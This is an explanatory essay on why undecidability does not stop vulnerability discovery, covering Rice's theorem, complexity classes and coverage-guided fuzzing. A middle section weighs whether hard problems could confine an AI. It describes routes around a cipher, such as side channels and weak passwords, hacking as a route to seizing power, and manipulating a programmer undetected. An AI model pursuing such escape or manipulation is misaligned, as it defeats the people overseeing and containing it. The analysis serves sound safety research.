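# Finding Software Vulnerabilities Despite the Undecidability of Program Analysis

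## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves possible

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a computer system break its own security rules. Attackers look for these flaws to steal data or take over machines, and defenders look for them so they can repair them first. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a flaw of a given kind, so computer scientists call this question undecidable. People and machines still find exploitable flaws in real software every day. Computer security researchers have long asked how much undecidability limits a determined searcher. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, because an AI system that found flaws easily could do a great deal through other people's computers.

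*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) adopts a definition of a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". Whether something is a vulnerability therefore depends on whose policy applies. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something the system should refuse. A witness is a concrete input that triggers the flaw and so proves it exists, whether or not anyone gains by it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. Once somebody publishes or patches it, it is a known flaw, but it remains dangerous on every machine that nobody has updated.

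Heartbleed, which researchers discovered in March 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library of some 600,000 lines that many web servers used to encrypt their traffic. One party to a connection could send a short message, state its length and ask for it back. The code copied as many bytes as the sender had stated, without checking the number (Cash and Ur, 2023, *Software Security Techniques*). A sender who overstated the length got back the message plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, possibly passwords or secret keys. A single such message is a witness, and very nearly an exploit as well.

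### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The undecidability of program analysis starts from the halting problem, the simpler problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it correctly in all cases. Suppose an algorithm H did. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program finishes when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H returns "finishes" and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H returned. So H is wrong about D, and no algorithm that is always correct can exist.

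Henry Gordon Rice generalized the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. By Rice's theorem, every question about what programs compute is undecidable unless it is trivial, meaning that the answer is the same for all programs. Whether a program returns 0 on some input is therefore undecidable. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "if", which can be answered by searching the text.

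In security the interesting behavior is often something that happens along the way, such as a read of memory that does not belong to the program. Two programs can produce identical outputs while only one of them makes a stray read, so this question falls slightly outside the letter of Rice's theorem. The proof carries over in a few lines, though. Take any program *a* and any input *i*, and write a new program *t*:

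```
t(x):
    run a on i, inside an interpreter that blocks stray reads
    read one byte outside t's own memory
```

The interpreter prevents *a* itself from causing a stray read. If *a* finishes on *i*, *t* reaches its second line and reads outside its memory, whatever *x* is. If *a* runs forever, *t* never reaches that line and makes no stray read. A checker that could tell, for every program, whether it ever reads outside its memory could therefore be used on *t* to find out whether *a* finishes on *i*. No algorithm can determine that for every *a* and *i*, so no such checker exists.

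The argument depends very little on memory. If the second line instead sends the password file to a stranger, the same argument shows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it does this. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) cites Rice's theorem alongside a related result by Cohen that no algorithm can detect malware in general.

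### One witness against all inputs

Turing's and Rice's results rule out a procedure that always stops with the right answer. They still allow one that always finds a flaw, such as a stray read, if there is one. The procedure lists all possible inputs in order of length and, in round *k*, runs the program on the first *k* inputs for *k* steps each. If some input triggers a stray read, it does so after a finite number of steps, so a late enough round reaches it. Whether some input triggers this flaw is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that the search eventually finds such an input if one exists but may run forever if none does.

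No such procedure exists for the opposite claim, that no input triggers the flaw. If one did, an analyst could decide an undecidable question by running the two searches side by side, since one of them would always stop. For much the same reason, no formula can calculate from a program's text how many fruitless rounds are enough to make it safe to stop looking. In practice, as Spring describes, if a fuzzer (a tool that runs a program on very many generated inputs and watches for failures) finds nothing in 300 hours, it is unclear what to believe about how many flaws remain.

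This applies to flaws that become visible at a definite moment. If an input makes a server compute forever, no finite amount of watching can prove that the server will never stop, so even the search for a "yes" fails. Engineers get round this by counting a server as broken if it has not answered within a fixed time, for example ten seconds, which a test can confirm.

The asymmetry favors the attacker, who needs only one input that leads to an exploit, though many inputs that crash a program do not. A defender who wants certainty must prove that all inputs are safe, and no general search can do that for every program.

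The attacker, however, has no assurance that a witness exists, and the search of a program without flaws continues until the money runs out. Spring remarks that both parties have essentially the same tools for finding unknown flaws, so a defender who only wants to find them sooner than the attacker faces the same semi-decidable question. But the defender cannot have a machine that can certify every flawless program.

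### How analysis tools live with the theorem

Any tool that gives a verdict on every program must be wrong about some of them. Designers can choose which kinds of mistakes a tool makes, or limit which programs it accepts.

Every failure that testing or fuzzing reports comes with an input that anyone can run again, so the reports are easy to trust. A clean result is much less conclusive because both methods miss flaws.

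Other tools err toward false alarms. An analysis is called sound if it never declares a faulty program safe. To be sound for all programs, it has to use a simplified model of each program's behavior that includes everything the program could do and usually some things it could not. Suppose a program squares a whole number, divides by 4 and uses the remainder to choose an entry in a table with two entries, numbered 0 and 1. The code is safe because the square of a whole number always leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4. An analysis that tracks only the range of each variable cannot use this fact, so it treats the remainder as anything from 0 to 3 and warns of an out-of-bounds read that cannot occur. A more precise analysis would avoid this alarm but raise false alarms on other programs. If a tool is allowed to answer "don't know", the user must decide whether to treat the doubtful programs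 as safe or suspect.

Some texts swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". In their lecture, Cash and Ur call an analysis "sound" if it has no false positives and "complete" if it has no false negatives. People who verify programs commonly use the words the other way round. In both uses, "sound" means "makes no false claims", but the claim is that flaws are present in the first use and that they are absent in the second.

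The remaining option is to accept only some programs. Languages such as Java and Python check each access to a table as the program runs and stop with an error if it falls outside. No program in such a language can make a stray read, so the property is trivial in Rice's sense and the theorem no longer applies. However, developers must write or rewrite their software in that language. Cash and Ur list the Linux kernel, the Apache web server and OpenSSL among large projects in C, C++ or assembly, which offer no such protection.

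A stricter variant accepts only programs that come with a proof, and a few programs have been proved free of whole classes of flaws this way. These proofs take human work because of Rice's theorem. According to *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019), no prover can be fully automatic across all programs, so users have to help, above all by supplying loop invariants. These are statements that hold before and after every pass through a loop, and non-experts find them difficult to write. It is less clear how much ordinary code could be verified without such help. Spring cites a study of 1,100 Android applications in which 22% of the non-trivial methods (the named pieces of code that make up a program) had at least one decidable property. That is a low bar, but it suggests that programmers often write code much simpler than the language permits.

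### Real computers are finite

Real computers, unlike Turing's machines, have limited memory. Cash and Ur concede in a disclaimer that Rice's theorem therefore does not strictly apply to the programs we run, but they add that its conclusion remains true in practice.

The objection is logically correct. A machine with finite memory has a finite number *N* of states, where a state is one complete assignment of values to everything the machine stores. If the machine runs without outside input for more than *N* steps, it must have repeated a state, and it will keep repeating the same sequence forever. So one can decide whether it halts by running it for *N* steps. If the machine does receive outside input, one can map which states lead to which others and search for a route to a forbidden state.

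Spring calculates *N* for a program that may use 3.5 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary phone could provide in 2020. Such a program has $256^{3{,}500{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, or about $10^{8{,}428{,}839{,}878}$. Cryptographers consider even the $2^{256}$ (about $10^{77}$) possible values of 32 bytes too many for anyone to search. Spring estimates that a program would have to fit into the equivalent of fewer than 14 bytes for checking every state to be practical.

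Spring also answers the objection by arguing that a program connected to a network in effect has an unlimited tape, because it can send and receive indefinitely. This argument is less convincing. A security analysis normally assumes that the other party may send anything, and under that assumption a program with fixed memory is still a finite machine, and what matters is how many states it has.

The number of states matters, however, only to someone who checks them one by one. In an example Spring gives, a loop over a one-kilobyte array can pass through any of $2^{8192}$ memory states, and a single invariant of a couple of dozen characters can describe them all. Spring argues that even if analysts found one such invariant for every kilobyte of the 3.5 gigabytes, they would still have $10^{1{,}028{,}912}$ possible combinations of invariants to examine. But a proof need not examine every combination,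 just as one can prove that addition is commutative without trying all pairs of numbers. The count shows that exhaustive checking is hopeless, but not how hard it is to find a flaw, or to prove that there is none, by other means.

### The hardest instance and the usual one

Complexity theory offers a finer measure of a problem's difficulty than the number of states. It studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The main distinction is between polynomial growth, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, and faster growth, which soon makes the worst cases unmanageable.

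For finite systems, the general problem is to decide whether any sequence of inputs, however long, can put a given program with *n* bits of memory into a forbidden state. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the description, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it, and few theorists expect one. One difficulty is that even the shortest input sequence that reaches the forbidden state may be too long to replay in practice.

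Attackers have no use for an input that is impractically long or takes impractically long to trigger a bug. A Heartbleed message was a few bytes long and worked immediately. The more practical question is whether an input within a fixed length can trigger an out-of-bounds read within a fixed number of steps. We can check a proposed input quickly by running the program on it. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly form the class NP, and this one is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in that class.

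3-SAT is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. An instance consists of a list of variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. The task is to decide whether some assignment meets all the conditions. Since a computer's steps are operations on bits, the bounded question about stray reads translates into an instance of 3-SAT.

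Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that NP-hard problems need more than polynomial time in the worst case. The conjecture was still unproven in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported this consensus in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. The grounds for it are partly sociological. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch lists the many failed attempts to find a fast algorithm, which are "not mathematical evidence". He also gives a more persuasive reason, that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. The evidence has been improving. In November 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, as Aaronson (2026) explains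 in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The exponential-time hypothesis, a related belief, has turned out to be false. It held that 3-SAT with *n* variables takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed *c* greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that beats this bound. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the method on October 16 without human input. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the main factor in OpenAI's running time as $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. That is still far more than polynomial, but its exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*.

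Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate that the algorithm simply tries every assignment on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so this landmark in complexity theory has not changed which formulas anyone can solve.

Practical solvers use a different method, conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses values until it hits a contradiction, works out which guesses caused it, and adds a condition that rules out that combination. Some quite small formulas still take impractically long to solve this way. The method often finishes quickly on formulas from real hardware and software, because they have a great deal of structure. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on Computational Complexity, that no version of the October algorithm will ever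 beat conflict-driven clause learning.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest instance of each size, which an attacker does not have to solve. A proof that P ≠ NP would not change how hard it is to solve the formulas that arise from web servers and phones. A proof that P = NP might not help much either, because, as Basu and Sabin note, it need not provide an algorithm fast enough to use. Cryptography is the exception, since its designers, unlike most programmers, deliberately choose hard instances.

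### Where the theorems do not reach

Turing's and Rice's results concern algorithms that must handle all programs. Whether a single program has a given flaw is trivially decidable, because either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. People may not know which one does, but that is ignorance about a particular program, and they can sometimes resolve it by reading the code.

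Rice's theorem does not settle individual cases, so it is still possible to prove that a particular program has a given property. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), a reply to Spring, describes a program that writes new modules in a loop, each from a template with five deliberate flaws. Inspecting the template is enough to prove that the total number of flaws grows without limit. Because the program is artificial, it is not evidence about ordinary software. Spring's claim that flaws in real software never run out needs support from something other than the theorem.

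Proof has a related limit, because any fixed, sound system of proof rules will be unable to prove the safety of some safe program. Otherwise, a search through all proofs could confirm the safety of every safe program, which no search can do. This result does not establish whether such programs turn up in practice. A programmer who writes a line that reads from a table usually has some reason to think that the index stays in range, and a proof can often follow that reason, but if the programmer had none, the line may well contain a flaw.

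The theorems also give no estimate of how much work it takes to find a flaw that exists. If a server makes a stray read only when a message contains one particular secret of 32 random bytes, the search by rounds would eventually find the flaw, but it would take longer than the remaining life of the sun. Heartbleed is semi-decidable in the same sense, yet one of its discoverers found it while going through OpenSSL line by line. The simplicity of a flaw also doesn't predict which method will find it. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity* mentions a one-line division by zero in Suricata, a network intrusion detection program, that years of fuzzing missed and a manual code audit found. Estimates of the work required have to come from experience with real programs and tools.

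Finally, mathematics does not determine what should count as a flaw. A stray read of secret keys is an easy case, because nobody's policy permits it. Spring gives a harder one. Some servers that translate internet names into addresses are meant to answer anyone, while others should answer only the members of one organization. Even if a public and a private server run the same software with the same settings, replying to a stranger is a vulnerability only on the private one.

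## The argument that hard problems would confine an AI

Limits on computation apply to machines as well as people, and some writers find this reassuring. Keith Adams, who helped set up Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, gives the fullest version of their argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He objects that forecasts about superintelligent AI rely on the word "intelligence", which nobody has defined well enough to prove anything about. Hardness does have a definition, because complexity theorists classify a problem by the best method that could exist for solving it on any ordinary computer, no matter who or what devises the method. If every possible method is slow on large instances, a superintelligence's method will be slow too.

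Adams concludes that hard problems, such as planning the shortest tour of many cities or packing the most valuable load into a bag, are so common that an AI would keep running into them just as people do. Adams also concludes that anyone who wants stronger barriers can build them out of hard problems, as cryptographers already do. Breaking a good cipher without the key takes an impractical amount of computation. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible values. A billion machines that each tested a billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Adding one bit to the key doubles that time but adds almost no work for the people who hold the key.

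A commenter on *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* takes a similar position. In that post, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda urges effective altruists to lead with the danger that AI or engineered diseases will wipe out humanity. The commenter, who is skeptical of that danger, points out that doubling the computing power spent on the packing problem lets one handle only one more item, and asks why intelligence should scale any better. The commenter thinks much talk of AI risk treats the AI as an oracle that instantly solves NP problems. They argue that an AI that designs tractors, for example, could escape human control only if it had a very accurate model of the people around it, and that such a model would almost certainly contain NP-complete subproblems (the hardest problems in NP). They conclude that no AI risk scenario can require solving NP problems "of more than modest size",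 and propose confining the AI with post-quantum cryptography, which uses ciphers that should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

### The argument step by step

The two versions combine into one argument:

1. Some problems are so hard that no reasoner can solve large instances of them with any amount of time and computing power it could realistically get.
2. An AI is a computer program, so this limit applies to it.
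3. Every way for an AI to take power from people includes a step that requires solving a large instance of such a problem, either because the world happens to be like that or because people have arranged it.
4. So no AI can take power from people.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true, and the second is hard to dispute. The first has less support than Adams suggests by calling hardness a matter of "settled theorems", because P ≠ NP is still a conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had come to feel by late November that a proof was not far off. Until somebody finds one, a cleverer searcher might succeed where others have failed, roughly as happened with the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026. So our knowledge of what is hard depends in part on the searchers' intelligence, which Adams hoped to keep out of the discussion.

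A result from the same month supports the hardness side. An OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of equations of the form $x_i - x_j = b_{ij} \pmod p$. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who studied the proof, states the conjecture in an abstract that Aaronson (2026) posted as *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*. The conjecture is that even if some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% of them is NP-hard once *p* is large enough. So for some problems, even a very poor approximation is NP-hard to find, just as a nearly perfect one is, at least in the worst case.

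### Worst cases and good-enough answers

The skeptic's own example shows how little NP-hardness can mean in practice. Suppose there are a thousand items, each weighing a whole number of grams, and the bag holds ten kilograms. A program can find the best selection without going through all $2^{1000}$ possibilities. It fills in a table of the best value it can get from the first item, the first two items and so on, for each weight limit from 0 to 10,000 grams. To fill in an entry, it uses two earlier ones to compare the best value with and without the newest item. About ten million such comparisons give the exact answer, and twice the computing power handles twice as many items. This is consistent with the problem being NP-hard, because the table becomes unmanageable if the weights and the limit have, say, a hundred digits, but few real packing problems involve such numbers.

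Some other hard problems can also be solved well enough in practice. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern mentions exact solutions to traveling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities and, by 2007, a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Chess is a stronger example because deciding who wins from a given position, on boards of any size, provably takes more than polynomial time. Machines still beat every human at standard chess because they only have to find better moves than their opponents. Gwern quotes Aaronson's similar remark that robots trying to defeat humanity would need better imperfect heuristics than ours, but would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly.

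The comparison with chess is evidence against the idea that naturally occurring problems would confine an AI. The argument is much weaker for barriers that people build on purpose, such as ciphers. An AI could be better than a person at guessing a 128-bit key and still have almost no chance of finding it.

The Cook–Levin theorem does not support the natural version of the argument, though the skeptic cites it as showing that many of the most interesting problems reduce to NP-complete ones. Every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, including easy ones such as checking whether a list is in order, so a reduction *to* 3-SAT shows only that a problem is no harder than 3-SAT. To show that some step in a takeover is hard, one would have to translate a known hard problem *into* that step. Even then, the result would cover a family of steps of growing size, while an AI faces one particular step. The forum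 post *10 quick takes about AGI* (2023) makes this second point about problems in general. A particular instance may have a regularity that somebody can exploit, or there may be a way to avoid the problem altogether.

Told that AI systems could rely on approximations, the skeptic grants that they often find pretty good solutions, but thinks this makes them "really cool tools" and not a threat to humanity's survival. Another commenter answers with a hypothetical AI that can break into 99% of the computer systems that anyone could break into with unlimited computation, and takes at most 10% longer than the theoretical minimum. Such an AI would be imperfect but still very dangerous. That seems right, unless the systems that matter most are all in the remaining 1%.

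A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* makes what may be a better objection, that approximations introduce uncertainty, which accumulates over a long plan, particularly one that depends on how people react. If a plan has ten steps and each independently works nine times out of ten, the whole plan works about 35% of the time. But when only one attempt has to succeed, more attempts improve the odds. An intruder with an independent 5% chance against each of a hundred targets has a 99.4% chance of getting into at least one. An attacker searching for flaws can also often practice on a private copy of the software, where failures carry no penalty and alert nobody. An attacker trying to persuade a particular person to hand over a password gets fewer second chances.

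In the Nanda thread, the skeptic makes a related point about persuasion. To manipulate a programmer without getting caught, an AI might need a model of that person as detailed as a model of the atmosphere, and the programmer's social media posts may not contain enough information to build one. This is a serious reason for doubt, but the obstacle is a lack of data, which neither more computation nor a proof that P = NP would supply.

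### Whether a small advantage matters

Most of Gwern's essay addresses a milder conclusion, that hardness would leave AI systems only slightly ahead of people. The essay quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who suggests that creating more intelligent minds may get disproportionately harder. If the effort needed to design a mind of intelligence *N* grows as $N^2$, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as that team. The successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. Naam infers that AI systems would not improve themselves in a runaway process.

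Gwern objects that the calculation holds resources fixed, although a capable agent could acquire more of them. Growth rates also leave out constant factors, so better code and specialized chips can make one program hundreds of times faster than another whose running time grows at the same rate. And a slightly better solution can have much better consequences. In security, for example, an attacker who finds a flaw one day before the defender does has a working zero-day for that day, however similar their abilities are.

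### Going around the mathematics

The proposal to confine an AI behind a cipher does not depend on these points about natural problems. If the designers choose the hard instance well, neither approximations nor a modest speed advantage will help the AI solve it. The usual reply is that intruders rarely attack the cipher itself.

In the thread under *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, one reply describes a computation that takes five or thirty seconds depending on a single bit of the secret key. Someone who notices whether the cooling fan comes on learns that bit, and the mathematical model in which the cipher is secure does not account for the fan. The same reply mentions easily guessed administrator passwords. Gwern draws on documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency. According to those documents, the agency intercepted computers in the mail to implant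 hardware, tapped private fiber-optic links and obtained keys through legal orders. Heartbleed could also reveal a secret key without any attack on the encryption.

These examples show that a strong cipher is not enough to confine an AI, which Adams need not deny. Adams acknowledges that the essay offers no finished method for turning cryptography into AI safety, and argues more modestly that people who want to halt AI research should base their case on something as rigorous as complexity theory. But the examples do undermine the skeptic's claim to know that a machine behind a post-quantum cipher could not "break out before the heat death of the universe". At best, the mathematics supports the claim that it could not break out *by breaking the cipher*.

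### Hacking as a route to power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists hacking as one of six strategic "superpowers", meaning tasks at which an AI might excel enough to gain great power over the world. Such an AI could find and use security flaws to escape from confinement, take over computing power across the internet, steal money, or seize infrastructure and military robots. The idea requires only that the AI can reach enough valuable targets without breaking a cipher.

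Similar concerns about the reach of hacking are now common in the industry, though they are mainly about people misusing AI. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure (beSpacific, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They also saw a chance for defenders to fix weaknesses that had built up over years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). A few days later OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest abilities in that area (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The companies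 evidently expect AI hacking to have large effects, but whether an AI with its own aims could turn break-ins into lasting power is a separate question.

In the Nanda thread, one commenter asks how intelligent an agent has to be to send the same malicious web request to a few million sites. The skeptic answers that people have tried this, that defenders would detect an AI doing it as they detect people, and that the problem is therefore manageable. This may well be true of many attacks, but the skeptic is no longer arguing from hardness, and instead accepts that the break-in is easy and relies on the defenders' response.

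### Three claims and the evidence for each

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims: that some tasks an intruder might face are intractable, that every route to power requires solving one, and that defenders can arrange for every route to require it.

Both sides largely accept that some tasks are intractable. *10 quick takes about AGI*, for instance, predicts that some ciphers will defeat even a superintelligence. A proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that any cipher is secure, because a cipher needs a quick way to generate problems that are almost always hard, and a secret that makes them easy for its owner. The best available evidence for a cipher's security is therefore how well it has withstood attacks by strong mathematicians and, increasingly, by AI systems. Some ciphers will fail this test. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their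 researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the new US post-quantum standards. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green had argued, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that AI was getting good at such attacks at the best possible time, during the switch to new ciphers. If the problems behind the new ciphers survive, people will have better reason to trust them. Green allows that AI may defeat all of them, or that secure public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate without first sharing a secret, may be impossible in principle.

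The claim that every route to power passes through an intractable task is far more ambitious, and a single route without one would refute it. Supporting it would require naming the hard step in each possible route and showing that the instances an AI would meet are themselves hard. Neither Adams nor the skeptic attempts this. One respondent asks the skeptic which large 3-SAT problems somebody must solve before the world can be destroyed. Histories of real intrusions are partial evidence, since they record whether the intruders ever had to solve a large hard problem. But an intruder who controls a company's computers is still a long way from controlling a country, and if some later step were intractable, easy break-ins would not refute the claim.

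Whether defenders can block every route with an intractable task depends mostly on engineering and organization. They would need sound ciphers, surrounding software with no usable flaws, and people who never give the keys away. They would also have to maintain all this while the AI did useful work, which normally requires giving it access to something. Researchers could learn more by testing whether capable AI systems can get out of, or into, the best-protected systems, especially if they reported every way around the cipher as well as attacks on it. Surveys of the protections ordinary organizations have in place would also help. Experts told Basu and Sabin that many organizations do not know which cryptographic algorithms they use, and that replacing the weak ones can mean physically replacing equipment.

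## Finding flaws by running programs on mutated inputs

The search by rounds is too slow to use in practice. Fuzzing replaces its list of all possible inputs with random variations on inputs that the program already accepts. It requires almost no understanding of the code, so it is a good first test of how well the difficulty of program analysis protects real software. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Miller and colleagues, who fed random strings to 88 programs around 1990 and crashed more than 24% of them.

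### How a fuzzer works

A fuzzer starts from a few valid inputs called seeds, such as small image files for an image library. It picks a seed, makes a random change and runs the program on the result. The change might delete a character, flip a bit, or join the first half of one file to the second half of another. If the program fails, the fuzzer saves the input as a witness. It repeats these steps until time runs out. Oh (2026) writes this loop in about ten lines of pseudocode in a university lecture.

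Somebody usually has to write a fuzz target, or harness, which is a short program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the part of the software under test. The fuzzer cannot reach code that the fuzz target never calls.

A fuzzer also needs a way to detect failures, because many memory errors are silent. A server with the Heartbleed flaw would read past the end of a message, send the reply and keep running. AddressSanitizer, a tool built into common compilers, turns such errors into crashes. It surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones and keeps a map of the bytes that the program may access. Before every read or write, a few added instructions check the map and stop the program with a report if the address is forbidden. The program takes roughly twice as long to run, but the slowdown is worth it to catch a stray read the first time it happens.

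Detectors of this kind catch only the types of error they were designed to detect. A server can admit the wrong user without making a memory error, so AddressSanitizer won't report the flaw. Fuzzing can find it only if someone first writes the security policy as a check that the program can fail.

The last ingredient is coverage feedback. When the compiler builds the program, it adds a small counter at each branch, where the program can go one way or another. After every run, the fuzzer checks the counters. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the input to the seeds and later mutates it further. Otherwise, it discards the input. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) and Google's libFuzzer, two of the most widely used fuzzers, both work this way. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury observe in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* that most generated inputs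 still follow the same few paths, and that a fuzzer explores much more if it focuses on seeds that follow rare paths.

### A four-byte check

Suppose a program handles a certain kind of record only if the input begins with the four letters FLAW, and the code that handles it contains a stray write:

```
if data[0] == 'F':
    if data[1] == 'L':
        if data[2] == 'A':
            if data[3] == 'W':
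                handle_record(data)    # contains the flaw
```

A byte has 256 possible values, so four bytes have $256^4$, or about 4.3 billion. A fuzzer that guesses all four at random and gets no feedback needs that many guesses on average. At a thousand runs a second, that takes about 50 days.

With coverage feedback, the fuzzer can solve the check one letter at a time. About one guess in 256 gets the first letter right. That input reaches the second line, a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it. Each remaining letter also takes about 256 guesses, for a total of about $4 \times 256 = 1{,}024$ guesses, or about one second. This estimate assumes that every mutation changes the right byte. If the fuzzer has to pick the position at random in a thousand-byte file, it needs about a million guesses, which is still about 4,000 times fewer than blind guessing.

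The trick depends on how the program makes the comparison. Compilers often compare all four bytes at once, as a single 32-bit number, so an input with three correct letters takes the same path as one with none. In July 2016 a post to AFL's mailing list, *Make AFL-fuzzing wide constants more viable with another llvm pass* (2016), proposed having the compiler break wide comparisons into single bytes. Three weeks later another post, *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016), announced a tool that rewrites comparisons so that AFL can work out the constant by itself. The program behaves the same, but in the ideal case the fuzzer gets past the check about four million times faster. Other methods work better for checks that cannot be split into bytes, such as a comparison with a checksum of the whole file.

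### Fuzzing as a public service

Google has fuzzed open-source software for free since December 2016 through its OSS-Fuzz service. Five months after the launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, reported that the service covered 47 projects, had found more than 1,000 bugs and was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day. At that rate, blind guessing gets through a four-byte check in under 40 seconds. An eight-byte check would take about 5,000 years, but a fuzzer that can solve it byte by byte needs only about 2,000 guesses.

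By 2020 Google was fuzzing its own software and other people's on more than 25,000 machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, report that this had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. The latest detailed official count, on Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, dates from May 2025 and lists over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. In July 2026 Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, announced that for memory errors in C and C++ the service now also tries to deliver a patch written by an AI agent. They report a false positive rate near zero for OSS-Fuzz, as one would expect when every report includes an input that triggers the bug.

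Despite undecidability, running programs on mutated inputs has found thousands of vulnerabilities with little analysis of the programs themselves. These totals do not show how much effort it takes to find the next one.

### The cost of one more flaw

Böhme and Falk tried to measure that cost. They ran libFuzzer on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz for six hours, four times each. They had to delete the seeds that these projects supplied, because with them the fuzzer soon found almost nothing new. They also ran libFuzzer on 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with at least one known vulnerability, for six hours, 20 times each. They ran AFL on six programs, including the video library FFmpeg, for four days or, in one case, three months. The experiments took more than four years of processor time in total.

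They report two regularities. First, doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws. One machine took almost six hours to crash 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs, and 512 machines would do it in under a minute. Second, finding more flaws in the same time requires exponentially more machines, because each doubling adds only about as many new flaws as the doubling before it. In the Google test suite, a straight line relating vulnerabilities found to the logarithm of the number of machines accounted for over 97% of the variation.

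Code coverage mostly followed the same pattern, and sometimes did worse. On Wireshark, a program that inspects network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did, by AFL's own measure. Coverage did better than the pattern only on the library libxml2, where it suddenly rose faster before settling into a second straight line.

However, Böhme and Falk simulated the 512 machines by dividing the time stamps in recordings from single machines, so that a crash after 64 minutes on one machine counted as a crash after one minute on 64. The finding that more machines make the same discoveries proportionally faster therefore follows from the arithmetic. The finding that each new discovery requires ever more machines rests on a real observation about time, which is that the longer a fuzzer runs, the longer one waits for the next discovery. This observation carries over to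 machines only if they share every useful input instantly and without overhead, an assumption Böhme and Falk state openly and call optimistic. In a preliminary trial with fuzzers running side by side, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share their inputs scaled little better than 32 blind ones.

### Why the cost rises

Their explanation treats fuzzing as drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back. Each input is a ball, and flaw *i* has a fixed chance $p_i$ of showing itself on any draw. After *n* draws the fuzzer has missed that flaw with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected number of flaws found is

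$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1-p_i)^n\right].$$

Take a program with five flaws. The easiest shows itself once in ten million inputs, and each of the others is ten times rarer than the one before. A single machine tries 100 million inputs a day, a little over a thousand a second. These are the chances of finding each flaw within one day:

| Chance per input | 1 machine | 10 machines | 100 machines |
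|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
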